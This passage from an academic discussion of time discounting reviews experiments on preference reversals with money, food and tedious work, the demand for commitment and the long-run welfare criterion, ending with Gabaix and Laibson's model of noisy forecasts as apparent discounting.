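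A curve fitted to a group may fit none of its members. We saw with Sozou's model that an average of exponential curves can be hyperbolic. Medians avoid this problem if the same people answer at every delay, because among exponential discounters the person with the middle rate gives the middle answer each time. Fitting a separate curve to each person also avoids it. Myerson and Green (1995) did this in *Discounting of delayed rewards* for young adults choosing between hypothetical sums of money, and hyperbola-like curves again described the choices better than exponential ones.

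### Two choices on one day

Green, Fristoe and Myerson reported in 1994 that people who preferred a smaller, earlier sum of hypothetical money to a larger, later one switched to the larger sum when the researchers added the same delay to both. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, shortened both delays instead, and 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one. Green, Myerson and Macaux, in *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*, found that people discounted the later of two sums less steeply the further away the sooner one was.

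These results are hard to reconcile with stationarity. Many researchers have also taken results like them as evidence that people abandon their plans, but Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) argue in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that this does not follow. One of their examples is a boy whose girlfriend's birthday is in three weeks. He may sensibly prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because only the $100 arrives in time to buy a present, and also prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. After 26 weeks he will still prefer the $110, because the birthday will have passed.

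Trust in the payer can have the same effect, as in Sozou's model. Suppose the immediate reward is cash and every later reward is a post-dated cheque. Anyone who thinks a cheque has less than a 91 per cent chance of being good should take $100 in cash over a cheque for $110. If both rewards are cheques and about equally likely to be good, the larger one is better, and it is still better once the first cheque has proved good.

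Both people violate stationarity and keep to their plans, because neither is time invariant, and a single session cannot reveal that.

### Asking the same people again

In 1983, Ainslie and Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme a sum of money on Friday or 25 per cent more on the following Monday. The patients chose early in the week and could choose again on Friday. Of the 30 changes of mind, 26 were towards the immediate money. But patients who had taken part before, or had watched others, may have known they could change their first choice and so given it little thought.

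Sayman and Öncüler (2009) used nearly the same design with 38 business students and found the opposite, with 29 changes towards the sooner sum and 66 towards the later one. Read and colleagues suspect that conversation influenced both results, because the participants in each study saw one another daily. Patients in recovery might encourage each other to have money for the weekend, and business students to take the better return.

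To avoid this, Read and colleagues ran two experiments by email. In one, 128 people answered on four consecutive Tuesdays. On the first Tuesday they chose between £20 within a day and £21 in a week, and between the options in similar pairs with later payment dates. On each of the following Tuesdays they chose again within each pair still to come. Every week the researchers paid one person in fifteen according to one of that person's choices.

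On the first Tuesday, 47 per cent took the smaller sum when it was immediate and 38 or 39 per cent when it was further away, the usual pattern for choices made on the same day. But people did not become more likely to take the smaller sum as its date approached. They switched to it 44 times, switched away from it 42 times, and repeated their earlier choice 298 times. By the fourth Tuesday, only 39 per cent took the smaller sum when it was immediate. As a group, they were roughly time consistent, but not stationary or time invariant, since they became more patient about immediate money over the month.

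In the other experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later they had an unexpected chance to choose again, and those who took the $20 received it within an hour. Nineteen people changed to the $20 and 20 changed to the $21. When asked why, several who had changed to the $20 mentioned something they had not foreseen. One had remembered her husband's birthday, and another had given notice at work and felt short of money.

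This result counts against some forms of discounting much more than others. If a person's weights are 1/(1 + kt), with t in weeks, she chooses the $21 in advance if k is below 1/37 and on the day if k is below 1/40. Only somebody whose k is between those values would switch to the $20, so a simple hyperbola predicts almost no reversals here. A constant present bias predicts many, because with a β of 0.9 nobody would wait two weeks for an extra 5 per cent when the smaller certificate was immediate. All 66 people who had planned to wait would then have switched, but 47 of them waited.

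### Testing all three properties at once

In the first week, Halevy asked first-year economics students in Vancouver how much they would need in a week to give up $100 immediately, and how much they would need in five weeks to give up $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, they answered the first question again. They chose each answer from a list of later sums between $99 and $110, in steps of a dollar. A student is stationary if the first two answers match, time invariant if the first and third match, and time consistent if the second and third match.

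Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 66 were stationary, 53 were time invariant and 56 were time consistent. Of the 59 students in a second experiment, 34 were stationary, 28 were time invariant and 25 were time consistent. Treating answers a dollar apart as equal raises the share of consistent students to 60 per cent in the main experiment and 56 per cent in the second. The second experiment ruled out one possible explanation of the consistency. In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's early or late choices counted, so a student could have made the two sets match to reduce risk. In the second, only the late choices counted, and students did not know beforehand that they would choose again.

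Among the inconsistent students, 37 of 61 in the main experiment and 22 of 34 in the second became less patient as the date approached. Neither split alone is far enough from half to rule out chance. Combined, they come to 59 of 95, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. So these data may show a real but modest tendency towards impatience.

In the main experiment, 25 students accounted for 18 of the 37 reversals towards impatience. These students always took the immediate money in at least one of the two lists that offered it, as someone short of cash might do. Among the other 92 students, 19 became less patient and 22 became more patient.

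Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, asked similar questions of 240 adults in rural Nigeria. Each person divided ten vouchers between the next day and a date one month away, and another ten between dates two and three months away. Two months later, the researchers returned unannounced, showed participants how they had divided the second set, and let them revise it. The gift was worth up to about three days' pay.

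As the dates approached, 76 people moved vouchers to the earlier date and 29 to the later one, a much clearer tendency than in Vancouver. But only 25 people, or 10.4 per cent, showed present bias in both the same-day comparison and the repeated one, as a hyperbolic discounter would. The other reversals had some connection with money troubles. Among people who had lost over 80 per cent of their wealth between the visits and had little access to credit, 47 per cent became less patient without having shown present bias on the first visit, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else.

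Someone who does not discount at all can behave this way. Suppose her well-being each month rises with the logarithm of her spending, and she expects to spend 100 in each of two months, not counting a gift of 20. She plans to divide the gift equally. When the first month comes, she finds she has only 80, so she takes the whole gift at once and spends 100 in both months. She appears present-biased, but her p is zero and her U has not changed.

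| Study | Became less patient | Became more patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, £20 or £21 | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, $20 or $21 | 19 | 20 |
| Halevy, main experiment | 37 | 24 |
| Halevy, second experiment | 22 | 12 |
| Janssens and colleagues | 76 | 29 |

### Money as a measure of impatience

The discounted utility model is about when people enjoy things, not when they are paid. In an example from Ericson and Laibson, an employee with enough money for the weekend has no reason to care whether her salary reaches the bank on Friday or Monday, however impatient she is for pleasure. If people treat dated sums as Ramsey described, a person who can borrow and save would look consistent in an experiment with money, even if she kept breaking her diets.

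This objection weakens the results that found no present bias, especially those with gift certificates, which people can keep for as long as they like. In reply, Read and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which immediate gift certificates produced the same response as immediate primary rewards such as food. In any case, the participants in these experiments did not behave like investors. Halevy's students wanted an average of $103.68 in a week to give up $100 now, which compounds to more than 500 per cent a year, so anyone with a credit card would do better to wait for the larger sum and borrow in the meantime.

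Rates this high cannot be pure time preference either. A student who discounted well-being at 3.7 per cent a week would give next summer's holiday about 15 per cent of the weight of this summer's. The answers probably also reflect a shortage of cash, some doubt about the payment, and the feeling that a few dollars are not worth waiting for. The students wanted proportionally more, 5.9 per cent, to wait a week for $10. Halevy tried to reduce the doubt by paying students in classes they had to attend anyway. Even so, 15 students in the main experiment violated stationarity but kept to their choices, as people who allow for risk would. Eight of them were more impatient about near dates, as they would be if they distrusted the payment at first. The other seven were more impatient about far dates, perhaps because they expected to miss classes late in the term.

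Choices about food, like the pigeon experiment, avoid the problem of borrowing. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose between fruit and junk food a week in advance, and again just before eating. Seventy people in the four groups of 50 switched to junk food, and only five switched to fruit. This is the strongest one-way pattern in any of the repeated tests, but a weight on delay need not be the cause. Read and colleagues write the present value of an outcome as the product of a discount for delay, the probability of getting it, and the value it will have when it arrives. The smell of frying bacon raises the last term, and would do so even if the bacon took longer to cook than an alternative with no smell.

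New information can also change the value people place on an option. In Christensen-Szalanski's study of childbirth, many women who had planned to do without anaesthesia changed their minds in labour. Nearly all who did so were having their first child, while women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. If impatience for relief had been the cause, experience should have made less difference. Experimenters have since studied choices about unpleasant work, which people cannot borrow or save as they can money.

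### How many people fit one discount function

A person whose everyday choices follow one exponential function, even one with no discounting, should give the same answer to all three of Halevy's questions. A person who applies a hyperbolic formula anew at each choice should give the same answer to both questions about immediate money and a more patient answer to the question about distant dates. The table applies these criteria to both of Halevy's experiments and to the Nigerian experiment. For the Nigerian experiment, Janssens and colleagues give only an upper limit for the second pattern.

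| Pattern of answers | Vancouver, main (117) | Vancouver, second (59) | Nigeria (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same: one exponential function | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) | 89 (37%) |
| Re-applied hyperbolic function | 3 (3%) | 5 (8%) | at most 25 (10%) |
| Neither | 73 (62%) | 32 (54%) | at least 126 (53%) |

The first row probably includes some mild hyperbolic discounters. A student with k = 0.04 a week would need $104 to give up $100 now and $103.45 to give up $100 in four weeks. On a list with steps of a dollar, she would switch at $104 both times. The second row is small however we count. The third row includes people who chose carelessly. If we treat answers a dollar apart as equal, its share falls to about 50 per cent in the main Vancouver experiment and 46 per cent in the second.

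The small share of people in the second row partly helps the discounting hypothesis. The theorem about planners created a difficulty for people who re-apply a hyperbolic formula, but few people in these experiments clearly fit that description. One exponential weight on delay is enough to describe the choices of the third or so who gave the same answer each time, at least for sums of this size over a few weeks.

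The third row is the problem. In the main experiment, 25 students were stationary in the first week but inconsistent four weeks later, as if their exponential rate had changed in between. Seven of them had become more patient, and the email experiments also found about as many changes towards patience as away from it. No constant p, exponential or hyperbolic, can explain why a person who planned to take £20 decides on the day to wait for £21. We could give her a new p each week, but then the hypothesis would fit anything she did. More plausibly, her circumstances or expectations changed, and if so, removing a fitted discount from her choices would not reveal what she values. None of these experimenters asked their subjects which of their two answers they would stand by on reflection.

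## Postponed work, commitment, and the proposal to remove present bias

In experiments on tedious work, unlike those on money, people feel the tedium at the time they chose for the work. Such experiments can also let people commit to their earlier plans, which comes closer to testing whether they stand by those plans or their later choices.

### From a plan to a postponement

Suppose filling in a tax form lowers a woman's well-being by 6 units that day and raises it by 8 units the next. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with a β of 0.7 and no other discount, so she gives everything after today 70 per cent of its full weight. Before the day she is due to fill it in, doing so is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 to her. On the day, the loss counts in full and the value is 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so she puts it off. Without any discount, the value would be 2 both beforehand and on the day.

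Whether she foresees this depends on the β she expects to have later, which economists write as β̂. She predicts that she will fill in the form tomorrow if β̂ × 8 is more than 6, that is, if β̂ is above 0.75. If she expects a β of 0.8, she will plan every day to fill in the form tomorrow and never do it. Economists call a person naive to the extent that β̂ exceeds β, and sophisticated if the two are equal. A sophisticated woman expects to put the form off, and the day before she would give up as much as 1.4 units to commit herself to filling it in, while a naive woman who expects to fill it in anyway would give up nothing.

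### Seven weeks of Greek letters and Tetris

In *Working Over Time* (2013, published as a journal article in 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger looked for this pattern in 102 people at Berkeley. Participants received $100 at the end if they finished seven weeks of sessions and $10 if they dropped out, so their pay didn't depend on when they worked.

In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. One job was to copy rows of blurred Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, and the other was to clear four lines in Tetris. Either task took a little under a minute. The exchange rate varied, so that a task done in week 2 removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from week 3. In week 2, participants made the same divisions again without seeing their first answers, but now the sooner work was due that day. A random draw then picked one division for them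 to carry out, with a 10 per cent chance that it came from week 1 rather than week 2. Before each set of choices, everyone had to do ten tasks of each job. This reminded them what the work was like and prevented them from avoiding logging on by moving everything to the other week.

In week 1, the 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came, they assigned 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. To turn this shift into a β, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that the discomfort of doing e tasks grows as (e + 10)^γ, where the 10 stands for the compulsory tasks. People's responses to the exchange rates give γ, and the change when the work became immediate gives β. The estimates are 1.59 for γ and 0.89 for β. At an exchange rate of one to one, a person who minimises her discounted discomfort on the day chooses

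(tasks now + 10) / (tasks later + 10) = β^(1/(γ − 1))

A person with the estimated values who had 50 tasks to divide between two weeks would plan to do 25 each week. On the day, she would do 21 or 22 and leave the rest for later.

The same people also divided sums of money between dates three or six weeks apart, with immediate payments in cash. Here β was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays the estimate includes. Among the 75 people with both measures, the correlation between a person's β for work and her β for money was −0.05. This is evidence against a single discount behind all of a person's choices, unless choices about money do not reveal how she discounts well-being, as the argument about borrowing and saving implies.

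People also varied a good deal around the average. By the individual estimates, 56 per cent were present-biased about work, but 29 per cent were biased the other way and took on more work than they had planned, which no positive discount explains. The shift averaged 6 per cent over both rounds, weeks 1 to 3 and weeks 4 to 6, which implies that it weakened to only about 3 per cent in the second round. Perhaps people learned to make more realistic plans.

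Some of the changes may have come from new information. A participant might discover on the day that she has an essay due, or that the Greek letters are duller than she remembered. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that if an experimenter knows only which option people preferred beforehand and which they preferred on the day, different assumptions about what they learned in between can explain the same revisions. Augenblick and colleagues partly answer this concern by arguing that someone who merely found the work harder than expected should respond differently to the exchange rates. Their simulations also suggest that uncertainty about the effort required would usually make β look closer to 1 than it is. They add that a person who expects new information should want to keep her options open, so she should not ask for commitment.

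### What people predict about their own work

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) offered 100 participants various wages for transcription work, to be done immediately or on later dates. People chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, which gives a β of about 0.83. They also overestimated how much immediate work they would choose when the later dates came. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, participants foresaw only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias, which implies a β̂ between 0.97 and 0.98 if β is 0.83.

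Fedyk (2024) used a similar design and also asked participants to predict other people's behavior. The participants had a β between 0.82 and 0.86. Their predictions about others implied a β of 0.87, which is nearly right, but their predictions about themselves implied no present bias.

Both designs paid people after all the work was done, and the estimates assume that a person has the same β for money as for work. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*. Their online experiment lasted three days and paid everyone on the third, so on the last day both the work and the pay were immediate. Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one and predicted a difference of 10 per cent. This suggests that they anticipated their own present bias much better than participants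 in the earlier studies did, although some of the improvement may be because they predicted their choices a day ahead rather than a week ahead.

| Experiment | β for work | β̂ for work | β for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | not measured | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81 to 0.84 | 1.00 to 1.01 | assumed equal to β for work |
| Fedyk | 0.82 to 0.86 | 1.03 to 1.05 | assumed equal to β for work |
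| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.93 to 1.09 |

The lowest estimates for work may be too low. Before their analysis, Cerrone and colleagues excluded the people who most often broke certain rules, one of which was that nobody should choose less work for a later day than for an earlier one. People with the opposite of present bias break that rule, so the exclusions probably removed some of them.

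The contrast between work and money is more robust. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) meta-analysed studies in which people divided a budget between two dates, as participants did at Berkeley. According to Cerrone and colleagues' summary, studies with money often show no statistically significant present bias on average, while those with work tend to show significant present bias, with a lower β.

Even for a single job, β may depend on the odds that a choice takes effect as well as on delay. In the Berkeley experiment, any one choice made on the day had only a 9 per cent chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. Workers showed far more present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. If this result holds up, the β from most of these experiments understates the bias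 in ordinary life, where people usually get what they choose. The x in f(x, U) would also change with the odds, as well as with the kind of reward.

### The demand for commitment

In week 4 of the Berkeley experiment, participants could choose how the next random draw would select the division of work they carried out. If they chose commitment, the draw would probably select a division they made that day. If they chose flexibility, it would probably select one they made in week 5, when the work was due. When both options were free, 47 of the 80 participants chose commitment. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91 per cent chose flexibility, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90 per cent chose commitment.

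If all 80 people had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have split at least as unevenly as 47 to 33 about 15 per cent of the time, so the total is weak evidence that anyone wanted commitment. Who chose it matters more. In the first three weeks, the people who later bound themselves had a β of 0.84, while the others had a β of 0.97, which is not clearly different from 1. A person's estimated β also predicted her choice, but sorting people into present-biased and not present-biased didn't predict it, at least in the data from those weeks.

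We can learn little from their refusal to pay 25 cents. Someone with the average β would plan to do 25 tasks each week and then do 21 or 22 on the day. If the estimated discomfort curve is right, holding her to the plan saves her, as she sees it in advance, only about a fifth of a task, or ten seconds of work on Greek letters. Under the plan, she does a few more tasks in week 5 and a few fewer in week 6, which nearly cancel out. For someone with a β of 0.84, the saving is still less than half a task.

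Larger stakes should produce more demand for commitment, but Ericson and Laibson list the rarity of pure commitment in markets as an open question. Naivety is one possible answer, since a person whose β̂ is close to 1 expects to keep her plans without help.

Some of the observed demand for commitment is noise. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members some contracts that penalized them for going too rarely and others that penalized them for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. These choices are hard to explain as remedies for the same weakness of will. Some people may have misjudged the offers or accepted them because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

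The same study found that making people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced their demand for commitment. This can happen because a partly naive person can overrate a contract. Suppose the woman with the tax form believes her β is 0.72, when it is actually 0.7, and could agree to an immediate penalty of 0.3 units for each day she puts the form off. With a β of 0.72, doing the form would leave her 0.24 units worse off on balance, so she expects the penalty to work. With a β of 0.7, it would leave her 0.4 units worse off, so she would accept the penalty and delay anyway. Once she understands this, she should turn the contract down.

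### Setting β to 1

Many economists who use quasi-hyperbolic weights to describe people also use them to judge what is good for people. They keep U and δ, set β to 1, and treat the resulting ranking as the person's real preference. This is the *long-run criterion*. It amounts to judging a choice from a date before any of its consequences. If those consequences begin one period later, their value at that date is

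V = β × [δU(c₁) + δ²U(c₂) + δ³U(c₃) + …]

and β, which multiplies everything, drops out of every comparison. The woman with the tax form agrees with the long-run criterion on every day except the one on which she has to fill it in.

The proposal to remove present bias is the closest idea in economics to the discounting hypothesis, but it removes only part of the discount. If δ is 0.95 a year, the long-run criterion values a benefit of 10 next year at 9.5 and a benefit of 15 in ten years at 9.0, so it favours the earlier one. With no discount, the later benefit is worth 50% more. An economist who accepts the long-run criterion therefore has to explain why a careful person would correct her β but keep her δ. The usual reason is that δ never causes a preference reversal, but this consistency doesn't mean she would endorse the discount.

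The experiments on work cannot show how large that remaining discount is. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a daily δ of 1.000 with a standard error of 0.004, using work dates a week apart. A δ of 0.992 is within the margin of error. That discount would hardly matter over a week, but over a year it would shrink a benefit to about 5 per cent of its size.

The choice of formula matters too. A hyperbolic discounter has no β to set to 1, but we can still ask how she ranks benefits in the distant future. If D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t), she gives a benefit one year from now 80 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today. She gives a benefit 101 years from now 99 per cent of the weight of the same benefit 100 years from now, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as both benefits move further away. Her ranking from a distance therefore approaches f(0, U), while a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with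 a δ of 0.95 still discounts by 5 per cent a year at any distance. We cannot learn from seven-week experiments which formula describes a person over decades.

### Whether to side with the planner

The planner and the woman at her desk are the same person, so anyone who applies the long-run criterion needs a reason to prefer the planner's ranking to the one she has at her desk. Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused" rather than "present-biased" for the general tendency, because "bias" implies a mistake. They list the right welfare criterion for choices over time as an open question in their field.

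In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) hold, roughly, that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. Where her choices conflict, they don't judge which option is better unless evidence other than the choices themselves shows that she made one of them in error, for example because she misunderstood the options.

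For the tax form, the planner and the woman on the day disagree only if the benefit is between 6 and about 8.6. The planner wants to do it if the benefit is above 6, and the woman on the day wants to do it if the benefit is above 6/0.7, or about 8.6. Suppose the benefit is 10. Doing the form today is then worth 1 to her, but doing it tomorrow looks better, at 0.7 × (10 − 6) = 2.8. If she is naive, she puts it off every day and never does it, although each day she would rather do it at once than never. Bernheim and Rangel can call that outcome bad without favouring the planner. She never does the form because she falsely predicts that she will do it tomorrow. If someone convinced her that she won't do it later, she would do it today, even with her β still at 0.7.

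The experiments on prediction provide independent evidence of this kind of error. But the long-run criterion depends on the claim that giving today extra weight is itself an error, and the experiments provide no such evidence for that claim.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that the woman herself shares the planner's ranking on every day but one, and that those days together outweigh the one. I don't think the number of days matters much, because the form takes her no effort on those other days, and people readily agree that somebody else should do an unpleasant job.

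A better answer is that most such tasks recur. Suppose a new form with a benefit of 8 arrives every week. If she follows a rule of always filling it in, she counts a net loss of 0.4 on today's form and a gain of 1.4 on each later one. Even with a form in front of her, she prefers that rule to never filling one in, so her preference between the two rules matches the long-run criterion every day.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the idea of a real preference underneath the bias. They accuse behavioural economists of picturing a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and argue that psychology gives no support for such an agent. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, for example, setting β to 1 leaves a coherent ranking because economists built the formula by adding one multiplier to an exponential function.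 Deleting the multiplier on paper does not show that the woman has a ranking without it.

However, a defender can avoid assuming an inner agent by treating the ranking with β at 1 as a forecast of what the woman would endorse if she thought the matter over, like the ranking with p at 0 in the discounting hypothesis. The charge then does not apply, but the defender has to check the forecast by getting people to think the matter over, and more precise estimates of β cannot replace that check.

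In *Escaping Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman doubt that the planner's preferences are any truer. Bryan Caplan, in his 2020 Econlib review, quotes their claim that the preferences paternalists favour are "often just as questionable on behavioral grounds". They argue partly that reversals are rare and run in both directions. The repeated tests with money give them some support, but they overstate their case. They say 10 per cent of people in Halevy's study were inconsistent, but the share was about 40 per cent in his main experiment, even if answers a dollar apart count as equal. The experiments on work also show a clearer tendency towards postponement.

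Rizzo and Whitman also ask why anyone should single out inconsistency as the problem, and this argument is harder to answer. In a study of 881 people by Berg and colleagues, those who chose inconsistently between earlier and later payments earned substantially more than those who chose consistently, because the consistent people were more impatient throughout. The long-run criterion would not change a consistently impatient person's ranking, since her β is already 1. Only reducing or removing her δ-type discounting would change it.

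Caplan replies that predictably changing one's mind is a strong sign of irrationality, and that discounting the future purely because it is the future is irrational even when done consistently. If the first claim is true, something is wrong with the pair of rankings, but we still don't know which one to correct. The second claim would commit him to zero discounting, which goes further than the long-run criterion, but it needs a separate argument.

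Planners also make mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin found signs of projection bias, the tendency to judge future feelings by present ones. Someone who plans next week's work while she is fresh may underrate how tired she will be. In that case, she is better informed when she sits down to work than she was when she made the plan.

### What a request for commitment shows

Ericson and Laibson give the example of a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. She has shown that she now prefers not to smoke tomorrow, and that she does not trust herself to abstain if she still has cigarettes. A plan to abstain would be weaker evidence, because she could make one without giving anything up.

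Asking for the cigarettes to be removed does not show that she expects to give in. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Toussaert (2018) in which people who expected to resist a temptation might still remove it because they expected resisting to be unpleasant. For such a person, the cigarettes make the evening less pleasant. That effect belongs in U, and no discount needs removing. The lack of a request also does not show that a person's rankings agree over time. She may be naive, value flexibility, or, like some agents with limited foresight, reverse her choices without having any use for commitment.

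Requests for commitment also come only from earlier selves. The saver can lock up next January's bonus, but next January's saver cannot go back and stop her. A present-biased planner always wants her later selves to be more patient than they will be, so her requests count against β. They do not also count against δ, because she would just as readily commit to the benefit of 10 next year over the 15 in ten years.

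The planner may be the one who is wrong. A woman who signs up months ahead for extra weekend shifts, with a penalty for cancelling, binds herself as firmly as the smoker does. When the weekend comes, she wants to spend it with her children, and if she thought carefully about both decisions, she might well endorse her wish to cancel.

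## Patient agents that choose as if they discounted

The woman who signed up for weekend shifts may not discount the future at all. Months ahead, she knew exactly what the shifts would pay but could only guess how much she would value a weekend with her children, and people sensibly give guesses less weight. If that explains her choice, it is an example of *as-if discounting*, behaviour that looks like discounting but has another cause.

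A patient agent may choose as if it discounted the future because it forecasts badly, or because it plans from an inaccurate picture of the world and does better by ignoring the distant future. In both cases, its considered values include little or no discount while its everyday choices reflect a heavier one, as the discounting hypothesis requires.

### A forecast that fades with distance

In their working paper *Myopia and Discounting* (2022, first released in 2017), Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who sees a pothole far ahead, thinks it is small, and realizes how deep it is too late to avoid it. Her mistake doesn't show that she cared less about the jolt because it was in the future. They argue that much apparent impatience likewise comes from misjudging distant events.

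The agent in their model gives every date equal weight but doesn't know how good a future benefit will be. When she imagines a benefit whose true value is u, she arrives at an estimate s, which is u plus a random error. The error averages zero, but its variance grows with the delay. She also knows that the values of benefits of this kind have mean µ and variance σ². In one of the paper's examples, the benefits are visits to Philadelphia, which are better in June than in January.

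If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best way to combine her estimate with what is usual is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. When the error at delay t has variance v(t), her forecast is

(s/v(t) + µ/σ²) / (1/v(t) + 1/σ²) = µ + D(t)(s − µ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + v(t)/σ²)

Since the errors in s cancel out, people who face the same benefit forecast µ + D(t)(u − µ) on average. The vaguer their picture of it, the closer they stay to the usual value. If each day of delay adds the same amount to the variance of the error, then v(t)/σ² = αt, where α is the amount added per day divided by σ², and

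D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function again, but unlike in Sozou's model, the reward is certain to arrive and only the agent's knowledge of it is poor.

Suppose that µ is 0 and α is 0.1 a day. At a delay of ten days D is 0.5, so people forecast, on average, that a benefit truly worth 12 will be worth 6, and most prefer a benefit of 8 now. But errors differ between people. If σ is 10, the error at ten days also has a standard deviation of 10, and 34 per cent of people imagine the later benefit vividly enough to wait for it.

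When the 8 is twenty days away and the 12 is thirty days away, the average forecasts are 2.7 and 3, and 52 per cent of people choose the 12. Twenty days later, only 34 per cent would still choose it. Although people know more by then, more of them choose the smaller benefit, because they can see the 8 clearly while the 12 is still ten days away and harder to forecast. Gabaix and Laibson write that everyone offered the choice on the day the earlier reward arrives would take it, but by their formula that is true only if nobody's forecast contains any error.

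An observer who knows both values can predict this reversal, but the agent can't. If she had reason to think that her forecast of the 12 would fall relative to the 8, she would lower it at once. She therefore has no reason to commit in advance and, like anyone who expects new information, would rather keep the choice open. Across all her choices, she will switch to the later reward as often as to the earlier one, provided that rewards vary as she believes. The one-way pattern of switching to the earlier reward appears when both rewards are better than she would expect without imagining them.

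The shape of the discount curve depends on how the error grows with delay. Exponential discounting at 5 per cent a year would require v(t)/σ² to be 0.05 after one year, 0.67 after ten and 168 after a hundred. Linear growth from the same start would bring it to only 5.3 after a hundred years. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions needed for exponential discounting "heroic".

If people see the present clearly and all later dates equally unclearly, D(t) drops once and then stays level, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a δ of 1. Someone who thinks of only some of the things that make a future event good or bad behaves in the same way. If she thinks of seven aspects out of ten, whatever the date, she responds on average to 70 per cent of the event's value. Her β is therefore 0.7, the same as that of the woman with the tax form, but she has no wish to commit herself.

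### Removing the discount from a forecaster's choices

When µ is zero, this agent fits the discounting hypothesis better than anyone in the experiments did. Her considered values weight all dates equally, and her everyday choices follow the same utilities multiplied by 1/(1 + αt), where α corresponds to p. Gabaix and Laibson prove that if an economist mistook her for a true discounter and fitted a discount function to enough of her choices, he would find exactly D(t). He would also recover her utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. Setting the fitted discount to zero would then give her considered values.

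The same procedure failed for Sozou's agent because the risk behind that agent's discount was real. Here the discount comes only from the agent's ignorance of the true values, and a friend who knew them would advise her to wait for the 12. The long-run criterion requires a choice between the planner and the person on the day, but no such choice is needed here because both want the same thing.

However, she can't improve her own choices by resolving not to discount. Suppose she imagines the later benefit as worth 12. With the same numbers, her best forecast is 6, with a mean squared error of 50. If she used 12 as her forecast instead, the mean squared error would double to 100, because high estimates are often high by chance. On reflection, she would endorse the forecast of 6 until she learned more. She cannot use f(0, U) herself, though a friend with better information can use it to advise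 her.

### A poor example of a good thing

A vague picture pulls the forecast towards µ, which has been zero so far. The table gives average forecasts when µ is 10 and α is still 0.1 a day.

| True value | µ | Now | In 10 days | In 30 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| −4 | 10 | −4 | 3 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

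Suppose a woman's visits to Philadelphia are usually worth 10 to her. She can go to a concert tonight that is worth 5 or visit Philadelphia in ten days, when the visit will be worth only 4. On average she forecasts that the visit will be worth 7, so she gives up the concert. If she knew the true values and didn't discount, she would choose the concert, and a positive discount would only make the visit look worse. A weight on delay could explain her choice only if it multiplied the visit's value by more than 1.25. Gabaix and Laibson call this "anti-discounting", and it occurs whenever the true value lies between zero and µ, which is 10 here. If the true value were −4, she would look forward to a visit that will make her miserable, and no positive weight on that value could explain her choosing to go.

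Perhaps we could still call this discounting if we measured value from a usual visit. The January visit is 6 worse than usual and the concert 5 worse, and halving the later shortfall reduces it to 3, which is less than the concert's 5. But an evening at home, originally worth 0, must also move down by 10, to −10. Going to the concert means staying at home in ten days' time, for a total of −5 − 10D. Waiting for the visit means staying at home tonight, for a total of −10 − 6D. The concert is still better for any D below 1.25.

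Gabaix and Laibson expect µ to be close to zero in many cases, partly because good and bad events are both common. That may be true of events in general, but people usually know what kind of event they are choosing, and holidays and dental appointments have different average values. Their point about opportunity costs is stronger. If a visit would replace other things she enjoys, its average net value may well be near zero. They also suggest that people may judge an event against what they expected of it. µ is then zero by definition, but the quantity being averaged is different from the one in her considered values, unless those also depend on her expectations.

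Even where µ causes no anti-discounting, it distorts the discount an observer would infer. In the paper's numerical pothole example, holes are worth −1 on average with a variance of 1, and the error in judging them from a distance has a variance of 9, so D is 0.1. On average, drivers forecast a value of −1.3 for a hole worth −4 and drive on, although swerving would have reduced their utility by only 2. An observer who divides the forecast by the true value gets a weight of 0.33. For a hole worth −2, the average forecast is −1.1 and the weight is 0.55.

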